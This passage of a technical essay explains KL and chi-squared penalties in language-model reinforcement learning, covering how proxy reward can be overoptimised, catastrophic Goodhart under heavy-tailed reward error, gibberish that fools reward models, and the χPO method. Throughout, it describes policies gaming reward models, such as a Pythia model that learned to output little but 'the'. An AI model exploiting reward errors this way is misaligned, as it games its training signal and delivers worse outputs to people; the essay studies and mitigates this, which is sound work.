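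Training methods also differ in where they apply the KL estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, explains that standard RLHF subtracts it from the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each response against others to the same prompt, adds it to the loss, the quantity the optimiser minimises. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a GRPO objective that uses K3 for this term.

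Whether the KL estimate goes in the reward or the loss matters because training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the weights affects the expected penalty by changing both the penalty on a given text and how often the policy produces that text. The correct gradient includes both effects. Code that puts the estimate in the reward treats it as a fixed number, so the gradient captures only the change in frequency. If the estimate is in the loss instead, the gradient captures only the change in the penalty on text already sampled.

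For K1, the effect on already sampled text averages zero, so the reward placement loses nothing and the loss placement loses everything. Shah and colleagues derived the gradients for K1 and K3 in both positions and then trained models with each:

| Estimator and placement | Average effect of the penalty on the update | Result on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Follows the reverse KL gradient | Stable, with the best accuracy of the four |
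| K1 in the loss | No pull towards the reference, only noise | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Follows the reverse KL gradient, but also pushes forward KL up | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Follows a forward KL gradient at each token | Stable, but less accurate than K1 in the reward |

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β between 0.05 and 1. At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward outperformed using K3 in the loss. The average relative gains on mathematics and college science questions were 6% and 19% for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama, respectively. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and in a further test on Qwen, these combinations also outperformed K3 in the loss alone.

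Shah and colleagues could not explain the difference in accuracy from their measurements of entropy and forward KL. Their experiments also do not measure overoptimisation, because a checker supplied the reward. Larger values of β generally lowered accuracy, and the run with no penalty did best in a code-reasoning test. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where responses come from older versions of the policy. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both stabilised asynchronous runs that were unstable without a penalty.

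The standard GRPO setting, with K3 in the loss, therefore restrains something other than reverse KL. With the same β, it pulls back less on a rare token that grows and more on a common one that takes over. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training has raised the probability of one from one in a million under the reference model to 0.5. The gradient pulling it back, measured on the gap between the two tokens' raw scores, is 3.45β for reverse KL and only 0.5β for K3 in the loss. If a token instead rises from 0.5 to 0.99, K3 in the loss pulls back about ten times harder than reverse KL does.

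*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that sampled it. Differentiating this ratio accounts for the missing change in how often that token is sampled, though not for the effect on the text that follows. DeepSeek's researchers made the change because the ordinary K3 gradient can become arbitrarily large when a token is much less likely under the current policy than under the reference, which destabilised training.

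K2 can also be used in the loss. Its gradient is the log density ratio times the gradient of the log-probability, which is the form that reverse KL requires, although its average is not the KL divergence. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses K2 because the ratio in K3 grows exponentially when the estimator covers a whole response.

### How widely developers still use it

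The KL penalty is still a normal part of RLHF. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as typical, and *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, gives it a weight of 0.1 to prevent overoptimisation.

Use of the KL penalty varies much more in RLVR. *DeepTool* (2026) sets β to zero for a model that reasons with tools. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on science and mathematics problems, drops the penalty because the trained policy and the reference policy would not both fit in the memory of its two GPUs. According to Shah and colleagues, the DAPO training system also drops it, both to save memory and to let the policy explore further from its starting point. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

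Other developers keep the KL penalty mainly for stability. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, removing the penalty made entropy collapse and the reward eventually crash. The probabilities computed by the training software and the sampling software also drifted further apart. With the penalty, the run improved steadily. A weak penalty may not be enough, however. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) tried a β of 0.001 on arithmetic puzzles, and the reward still fell to zero around step 900. The paper tested no other β in that setting, though a sufficiently strong penalty did stabilise a related algorithm.

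These reports are too few to show what share of developers use the penalty, but they show that it is often weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common β in RLVR and treats 1 as a stress test. For rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.04 allows a density ratio of up to e²⁵, or 72 billion. The original form of GRPO can weaken the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. If 1% of responses are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so a β of 0.04 initially acts like 0.004. *DeepSeek-V3.2* leaves out this division.

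At such strengths, the penalty may steady training, but it does almost nothing to stop the optimal policy from concentrating on a rare response that scores well. Some recipes also measure KL from a recent policy instead of the original reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed under sparse rewards without a KL term, but that term compared the policy with the recent version that had generated the samples. PPO and GRPO also use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor from a recent policy in one round of updates. Neither this kind of KL term nor clipping keeps the model near its original reference, because small changes can compound over many rounds. For example, a token whose probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of 100 rounds becomes 83 million times more likely.

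## Rare but extreme reward errors under a KL limit

When the reward has an upper bound, a KL penalty limits how much more likely any response can become, though the limit may be loose. Without an upper bound, there may be no limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme rewards are common enough under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, some policy reaches that average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. They call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart if true reward ends up no higher than it was under the reference policy, even if the outputs are harmless.

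### Heavy and light tails

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Let p_t be the probability that a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above t. The distribution of proxy rewards is heavy-tailed if p_t falls more slowly than every exponential, so that e^(at) × p_t grows without limit for every positive a. Tails that fall as 1/t³ or e^(−√t) are heavy, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

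A language model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many responses, so their rewards always have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

### How a small divergence can buy a large reward

We choose a number c and a threshold t larger than c. We then multiply the probability of every response with a reward above t by one common factor, so that their total probability is c/t, and scale down the probabilities of all other responses by another common factor.

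The average reward then rises by (c/t − p_t) times the gap between the average reward above the threshold and the average below it. If the reference average is zero, the average above the threshold exceeds t and the average below it is negative, so the gap is more than t and the gain is more than c − t·p_t. Because the reference average is finite, t·p_t shrinks to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least about c for large t.

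As for the cost, all density ratios within each group are equal, so the KL divergence is exactly that of a two-outcome distribution. Its main term is

(c/t) · ln((c/t)/p_t), which is less than (c/t) · ln(1/p_t)

With a heavy tail, ln(1/p_t) is eventually smaller than a·t for every positive a. The KL divergence is then below c·a, and since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero as t grows. This holds for any c, so the gain can be as large as we like.

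Suppose, for example, that rewards start at 1 and have a tail of 1/t³, which gives an average of 1.5. With c = 10 the construction gives:

| Threshold t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 15.0 | 0.020 | 1 million |
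| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The gain is 15 instead of 10 because rewards above t average 1.5t under this tail.

With an exponential tail, p_t = e^(−t), the term ln(1/p_t) equals t, which cancels the t in c/t and leaves a KL divergence of about c nats. The same construction needs 9.7 nats to gain 10 units of reward at t = 100 and 9.99 nats at t = 10,000, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the divergence needed. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, the best possible policy raises the average reward from 1 to about 3.15, and under a limit of 0.01 nats to about 1.15. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails generally, a finite KL limit allows only a finite gain, which shrinks to zero as the limit does.

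The construction carries over to language models because a policy can, in principle, produce any distribution over whole responses, and the reward depends only on the finished response. If the true reward V has a light tail, a KL close to zero also keeps the average of V close to its starting value, so almost all of the gain comes from error. This part of the result doesn't assume that error and V are independent. If V is also heavy-tailed, a KL limit barely constrains its average, and an earlier blog post on the same result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that true reward could even fall without limit.

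Raising the penalty weight β does not help, because a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence. Reward minus penalty therefore has no maximum for any β, and the normalising sum Z in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite.

### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that a penalised run would increase both reward and KL, and true reward might then rise too. They are more worried about a hard KL limit. Using an informal model rather than a proof, they argue that once the average proxy reward is very large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

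Such a policy would also be hard to recognise from its outputs, because in the last row of the table it departs from the reference in only one response out of 100,000. A commenter on the blog post objected that the extreme responses must appear during training before the policy can learn them, and that rewards large enough to matter would be easy to spot as outliers. The author conceded that detection was difficult but not impossible, and said the main concern was future training methods that optimise better or are harder to inspect.

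I think the objection is strong for present methods, because a training run is very unlikely to sample a one-in-a-billion response unless earlier updates have already made it more common.

Kwa and colleagues did produce the failure by making the exploit easy to find. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, used a reward model's score as the true reward, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the penalty to target a KL of 0.5. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often, and later wrote little except "the", while the proxy reward passed one billion. In this setup, a small change to a response could always raise its score, so training could increase the reward gradually. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

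### Light-tailed errors and the independence assumption

If the error X is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). When the error is independent of true reward, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. True reward rises just as it would if training had used V itself with the same β. (For this to work at every β, the tails must be lighter than every exponential. With an exactly exponential tail, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

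Suppose the true reward V and the error X are normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At the optimum, V rises by 4/β, X rises by 1/β, and the KL is 2.5/β². For β = 0.5, true reward rises by 8 units and error by 2, with a KL of 10 nats. True reward grows with the square root of KL, as in the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, but here it never falls.

Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast between heavy and light tails for a policy that samples from the reference and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Its KL is ln(1/p_t), where p_t is the probability that a reference response passes, so it grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and their tails fall fast enough, the average true reward of the remaining responses also grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward V has a sufficiently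 lighter tail, that average returns to the reference average, because a very large sum of two such variables nearly always comes from one extreme term, which here is the error. Heavy-tailed error can therefore make optimisation fail at large divergences as well as at tiny ones.

Independence means that you can't infer anything about how good a response is from how much the reward model overrates it. That is hard to believe, because padding and flattery raise the score and often make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues concede that the assumption seems to fail in practice, and they think this is why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

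The assumption is also hard to weaken. In one of their counterexamples, V is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Yet nearly all very high proxy scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting on a high score cannot push average true reward above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the upper end of the range, so it is 1. The point survives.)

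Something similar happens with real reward models. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. When they do, the very highest scores tend to belong to wrong answers, even if both groups' scores are normally distributed. However, a heavy tail does no harm if correct answers dominate it.

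Overoptimisation can occur under a KL penalty even when scores have light tails. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 for wrong answers. The KL-penalised optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β − 0.345/β²). As β falls, the odds first rise to about twice their original value at β = 0.69. They return to their original value at β = 0.345 and fall below 3% of it at β = 0.2.

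### What tail measurements have found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's scores were close to normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than normal and one outlier. Because random tokens make a poor reference policy, they also generated 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens with Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Starling's scores for these looked approximately normal.

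Sampling reveals little about very rare responses, so they also ran the automated search described earlier, with Starling as its target. The best string scored only 2.24. A policy that gave this string in 1% of responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model and would raise the average reward by about 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could return only the top 1 in 630,000 of the reference model's responses, ranked by reward, which would raise the average far more.

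This comparison gives a useful test for any exploit that consists of one exact string. The KL divergence from shifting probability onto the string is roughly proportional to the string's negative log-probability, here about 1,340, so the exploit can greatly raise expected reward with little divergence only if the string's reward is large compared with that number.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports later searches that found gibberish with average scores of about 34 and 44 from a leading reward model, which gave GPT-5's answers 17.5 and random tokens about −3.4. Random sampling can evidently miss such extreme scores. Whether this text undermines a KL limit depends on how improbable it is under the reference policy.

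Measurements on ordinary text still point to light tails. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, took two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and sampled 5,000 completions of each. A normal tail fitted the top 20% of scores with R² of 0.996 and 0.999, and nine further partial answers looked similar. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that scores for single-token responses are skewed to the right in every reward model tested, but a skewed distribution can still have a light tail. The tail index in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes how scores between 0 and 1 cluster towards the maximum, so it isn't evidence of heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' sense either.

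Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives reasons for caution about these results. With 2,000 prompts per condition, the estimated tail index of a model's toxicity scores differed by 0.28 between a clean and a perturbed version. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Scores confined between 0 and 1 also looked heavy-tailed until Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale, where the tails were light. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit an explicit tail distribution or check whether their estimates were stable.

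Even with a better estimator, a sample of 30,000 responses gives no direct evidence about responses rarer than about one in 30,000, and every row of the table above concerns responses of one in a million or rarer. The evidence supports light tails over the range that people have sampled, for a handful of reward models on ordinary text.

Rewards that don't come from a reward model, however, are likely to have heavy tails in some settings, according to the blog post. These include settings where an agent earns money, can exploit a physics simulator to reach values thousands of times higher than normal, or can persuade a rater to write down an enormous number.

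### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward. If every reward lies in a range of width R, a KL limit of K nats allows the average reward to rise by at most R·√(K/2), because the total variation distance is at most √(K/2). With R = 1 and K = 0.02, the gain is at most 0.1. The gain therefore shrinks to zero as the KL does, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart in its strict form. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, has a similar effect. One extreme response among eight gets a standardised score of at most about 2.6, whatever its raw reward.

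The reward has to be bounded for each response. Kwa and colleagues warn against applying a bounded function to the average reward instead. Once that function levels off, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the KL, which it can do by relying on ever rarer and more extreme responses.

Bounding rewards can also distort the goal. If a developer clips a trading agent's rewards to a fixed range, the agent may receive the same reward for a huge gain as for a large one, and the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one. A bound also doesn't stop ordinary reward hacking. The one-in-a-million exploit that came to dominate the model's outputs at β = 0.05 had a reward of only 1.

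### Which tails a chi-squared limit can handle

In the table above, χ² rises as KL falls, so a χ² limit would rule these policies out, but it would not rule out similar policies for every heavy-tailed reward error.

Under a χ² limit of C, responses with rewards above t, which have a small reference probability p_t, can reach a probability of about √(C·p_t). If their rewards are just above t, they contribute about t·√(C·p_t) to the average reward. When p_t falls as 1/t³, this contribution is √(C/t), which approaches zero as t increases. When p_t falls as 1/t^1.5, the contribution is √C · t^0.25, which keeps growing. With C = 1, responses with rewards around 10⁸ could then contribute 100, and those with rewards around 10¹² could contribute 1,000.

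A χ² limit bounds the gain in average reward only if the reward has a finite variance under the reference policy. The gain equals the reference average of (density ratio − 1) × (reward − mean reward). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a χ² limit of C therefore keeps the gain to at most √C times the reward's standard deviation. For the 1/t³ tail the standard deviation is 0.87, so a χ² limit of 1 allows a gain of at most 0.87, while any KL limit above zero allows an unlimited gain. If rewards are never negative, a cap of M on the density ratio requires only a finite mean, because the average reward can grow at most M-fold.

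| Reward tail under the reference policy | Gain under a KL limit | Gain under a χ² limit | Gain under a ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or exponential | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| e^(−√t) | Unlimited | Limited | Limited |
| 1/t³ | Unlimited | Limited | Limited |
| 1/t^1.5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Limited |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove related bounds for tails like the one in the second row. They use Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²) at order 2 and approaches KL as the order falls to 1. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on proxy scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the ranking of responses but makes the tail heavy. They used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. This score rose and then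 collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10.

The result agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the tail. The penalty weight was always 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also penalised any given policy at least as heavily as KL did. A fairer test would compare them with a stronger KL penalty.

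Limiting how far proxy reward can rise also does not guarantee that true reward will improve. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound applies separately to true reward V and error X, so under a χ² limit of C, the average of each can move by at most √C times that variable's standard deviation, in either direction. This caps the damage from extreme errors, but a policy within the limit can still increase error while reducing true reward.

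## Training with a chi-squared penalty

A χ² penalty can cap the damage from extreme reward errors. If developers choose its weight well, training also maximises a cautious estimate of true reward that allows for the reward model's likely error. Huang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, called χ²-preference optimisation (χPO).

### The best policy under a χ² penalty

Suppose that training maximises

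(average proxy reward) − (β/2) × χ²

and let t be the density ratio of a response y. Moving a little probability onto y adds r(y) to the average reward and β(t − 1) to the penalty, per unit of probability moved. At the optimum, r(y) − β(t − 1) must have the same value for every response that keeps any probability. Otherwise, shifting probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the objective. If we call the common value λ and solve for t, we get

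π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. It equals the reference policy's average reward if no response reaches zero, and is higher if some do.

The density ratio therefore grows linearly with the reward, and if rewards lie between 0 and R, it cannot exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is 11, compared with about 22,000 under a KL penalty.

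The one-in-a-million exploit that scores 1 while everything else scores 0 shows the difference:

| β | Probability of the exploit under β × KL | Probability of the exploit under (β/2) × χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 0.000006 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.000011 |
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.000021 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

Under the χ² penalty, the exploit's probability rises gradually as β falls. The model puts all its probability on the exploit only when β reaches about one in a million, which is the exploit's probability under the reference model.

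The two penalties can be compared fairly at the same β for small changes, because KL is close to half of χ² when every probability ratio is near 1. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that the two divergences differ little if the model cannot move far from its reference. They differ greatly once a ratio is large. When a response is already 1,000 times more likely than before, the χ² penalty grows at a rate of 999β per unit of probability added to it. The KL penalty grows at a rate only 6.9β higher than it does for a response whose probability has not changed.

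A χ² penalty is much better than a KL penalty at restraining rare exploits, but it can eliminate a common response that a KL penalty would keep. Suppose that two responses each have a reference probability of 0.5, their proxy rewards differ by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The KL-penalised optimum gives the lower-scoring response a probability of 0.12, while the χ²-penalised optimum gives it zero.

The formula also shows when true reward improves. As long as β is large enough that no response reaches zero, each ratio is a linear function of the proxy reward. The average true reward then changes by

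(covariance of proxy and true reward under the reference policy) / β

so it rises exactly when the two rewards correlate positively over the reference policy's responses. With a smaller β, some responses reach zero and the formula no longer holds.

### How errors carry over to the new policy

Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, and let ε be its root-mean-square error over the reference policy's responses, which here also make up its training data. The average size of the error under a new policy is

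Σ π(y)·|e(y)| = Σ π_ref(y)·t(y)·|e(y)| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · ε

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of the density ratio under the reference policy is √(1 + χ²). A policy with a χ² of 3 therefore has an average error of at most 2ε.

Comparisons between responses give information only about differences in reward. Huang and colleagues therefore prove their version, by the same argument, for the error in the estimated reward difference between a response from the new policy and one from the reference policy.

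Suppose a reward model is exactly right except that it overrates a one-in-a-million exploit by 1. Its root-mean-square error on reference responses is 0.001, and a test on 10,000 of them would have a 99% chance of finding no error. If a policy raises the exploit's probability to 0.095, which takes 1 nat of KL, the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is 0.095, or 95 times the original root-mean-square error. The policy's χ² is about 9,000, so the bound gives the same factor of 95.

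No similar bound is possible for KL. If the exploit has a reference probability of one in a trillion, the root-mean-square error is only one in a million. Yet a KL limit of 1 nat allows the exploit to reach a probability of 0.043, so the error can grow 43,000-fold. At the same KL limit, this factor grows without bound as the exploit becomes rarer.

### How the penalty cancels the error

Write "true gain" for the rise in average true reward over the reference policy, and "proxy gain" for the same rise in proxy reward. A slightly sharper form of the argument above shows that they differ by at most ε√χ², so

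true gain ≥ proxy gain − ε√χ²

Because the square of √β·√χ² − ε/√β cannot be negative, ε√χ² is at most (β/2)χ² + ε²/(2β). Substituting this gives

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − (β/2)χ²] − ε²/(2β)

The bracketed expression is the training objective, apart from a constant, and the last term does not depend on the policy. Training with the penalty therefore maximises a lower bound on the true gain. The penalty accounts for the part of the error that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

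Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy must learn from a fixed set of data, call this pessimism. A pessimistic method assigns a lower value to a response when the data contain little information about it. A response that is common under the new policy and rare in the data has a high density ratio, so the χ² penalty discourages it.

The bracketed expression is zero for the reference policy, so it is at least zero for the optimal policy. The optimal policy's true reward therefore can't be more than ε²/(2β) below the reference policy's. With ε and β both equal to 0.1, the largest possible drop in true reward is 0.05.

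The optimum also scores at least as well in the bracket as any other policy that a developer might have wanted. If that comparison policy has a χ² of c, the trained policy's true reward falls short of it by at most

ε√c + (β/2)c + ε²/(2β)

The second term grows with β, because a strong penalty keeps the policy from moving towards a good target. The third grows as β shrinks, because a weak penalty allows more overoptimisation. The best choice is β = ε/√c, which makes the total 2ε√c.

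This choice requires knowing c, which depends on a good policy that nobody has found. A developer who sets β = ε gets the same bound of 2ε when c is 1, but a bound of about 60ε instead of 20ε when c is 100. Huang and colleagues show that some value of β achieves the better rate against all comparison policies at once, but they know of no way to find it from the data.

### From DPO to χPO

Developers could apply the χ² penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model. Huang and colleagues mainly pursue a shorter procedure that builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

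DPO does without a separate reward model by running the formula for the KL-penalised optimum backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(y) = β ln t(y) + (a constant for the prompt)

so every policy implies a reward. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses, and the constant cancels in that difference. DPO therefore adjusts the policy directly so that its implied rewards explain the human choices. For each pair in which people preferred response a to response b, it raises

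ln σ(β ln t(a) − β ln t(b))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converts a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The training code needs the two responses' probabilities under the policy and the reference, and it doesn't have to sample new text.

χPO keeps everything except the function that turns a density ratio into a reward, called the link. In place of ln t it uses

t + ln t

This link function corresponds to a penalty of (β/2)χ² plus β times KL. Its linear term dominates for ratios well above 1, and its logarithm dominates for ratios near zero.

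The new link function reduces how far the policy must move to fit a preference. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the data imply that one response's reward is 1 higher than that of another response, whose probability has not changed. DPO fits this difference by making the better response 22,026 times more likely than under the reference model, while χPO makes it only 8.8 times more likely.

The KL term is needed because the optimal policy under a χ² penalty alone sets some probabilities to exactly zero. Two bad responses of different quality can both end up at zero, and then their rewards can't be recovered from the policy. The logarithm prevents this because it falls without limit as the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's approaches zero, so every reward corresponds to a different positive ratio. The weight on the logarithm hardly matters in theory, since Huang and colleagues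 prove nearly the same guarantee for any weight above 0 and up to 1.

χPO also clips the implied difference in reward between the two responses to the range from −2R to 2R. True differences never exceed R, so the clip does not interfere with a correct policy. It does stop training from gaining anything by pushing an implied difference ever higher, which the term t could otherwise do very quickly.

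Any policy that χPO fits is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for the reward the policy implies. Huang and colleagues can therefore use the cancellation argument even though χPO never computes a χ² divergence.

The version with a separate reward model replaces the average density ratio in the penalty with the average of π/(π_ref + ηπ), where η is a small positive number. No response can then contribute more than 1/η, which keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating an estimate made from samples. This version has a similar proven guarantee, but the experiments test only χPO.

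### What the sample bound promises

With n human comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO's shortfall against a comparison policy is at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · L / n)

Here C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, and V is an upper bound on the differences in implied reward. L is the logarithm of the ratio between the number of policies that training could choose from and the accepted probability of failure.

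C is the important quantity because it measures coverage of the comparison policy alone. If a good policy draws its answers from a set that holds half of the reference probability, C can be as low as 2, and a moderate amount of data is enough to match that policy, even if the network could also represent policies that the data hardly cover. Learning theorists call this single-policy concentrability. For DPO and other methods without pessimism, the corresponding bounds depend on the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class, so the data must cover every policy that training might select, including those that produce only exploits.

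The bound holds for all comparison policies at once, so a developer does not need to identify the good policy in advance. It is weak for policies that the data barely cover. To compete with a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response, χPO needs about 500,000 times as many preference comparisons as it does when C is 2.

The bound is far too loose to use as a numerical guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, only 1,000 candidate policies, 95% confidence, C = 2 and V = 2, the explicit constants in the appendix require about 2 billion comparisons to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1. The factor e^(2R) loosens the bound further for wider reward ranges, since it is about 7 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. This factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which people almost always choose a response that is far better than the other, so their choices reveal little about how much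 better it is.

The guarantee also requires bounded rewards and a network that can represent the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues argue that bounding the implied rewards loses nothing in principle, because the optimal policy satisfies the bound and one could discard every policy that does not. Nobody can check the bound over all pairs of responses for a real language model, which is another reason for clipping.

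The assumption that human choices follow an underlying reward is harder to drop. Some preferences are circular, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, and no reward can represent them. The usual goal is then a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that data covering one such policy are not enough to learn one. They construct two cases in which a best policy has density ratios of at most 2 and the learner knows that one of only two preference models is correct. For any algorithm and any amount of data, in at least one of these cases some rival beats the learned policy at least about 53% of the time, on average over datasets. To know that no rival beats a policy, a learner must know how the policy performs against its rivals, and the data may not include them. An iterative version of χPO has a guarantee in this setting, but only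 if the data also cover a good response to each rival.

### A reward model that guesses wrong

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two penalties with a single prompt and four possible responses. With n = 10 comparisons in the dataset, the example looks like this:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Wrong reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
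| Good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The learner chooses between two candidate rewards, the true one and a wrong one. There is a 12% chance that none of the ten pairs contains the good or the bad response. In that case, the data fit both rewards equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. It cannot identify the good response, but it could still do well by giving the safe one, which earns 0.5.

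With β = 0.1 and the wrong reward model, the optimal policies are:

| Penalty | Probability of the safe response | Probability of the bad response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| KL | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| χ² | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| χ² and KL together (χPO) | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Under the KL penalty, the bad response's weight rises by a factor of e¹⁰ and the safe response's by only e⁵, which more than offsets the safe response's tenfold advantage in initial probability. The safe response loses most of its probability even though it beats the poor one in the comparisons. Similarly, DPO users often find that training lowers the probability of preferred responses as well as rejected ones. In this example, the χ² penalty raises the safe response's probability instead.

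A stronger KL penalty would also do better, so comparing the two penalties at a single value of β is not decisive. When each penalty uses its own best β, the average true reward is 0.34 under KL (at β = 0.56) and 0.42 under χ² (at β = 0.3). The χ² penalty still does better, but by much less than in the table.

Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to show that no choice of β fixes the problem with the KL penalty. On this prompt, the safe response is only slightly better than the others. A KL penalty strong enough to stop the policy from favouring the bad response on the first prompt is too strong to let it gain the small improvement on the second. As the dataset size n grows, the KL-penalised policy's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/ln n, while χPO's shrinks like 1/√n.

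That is an exponential difference in the amount of data needed, but the loss guaranteed by the proof is small. For a million comparisons, the stronger KL penalties lead to a loss of at least 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example shows that KL can fail where χ² succeeds, but it does not show that ordinary datasets produce large failures of this kind.

### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR dataset, in which a model summarises online posts. They started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained on about 93,000 comparisons, using three random seeds. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries against the reference summaries in the dataset, on 512 prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins, with standard errors:

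| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

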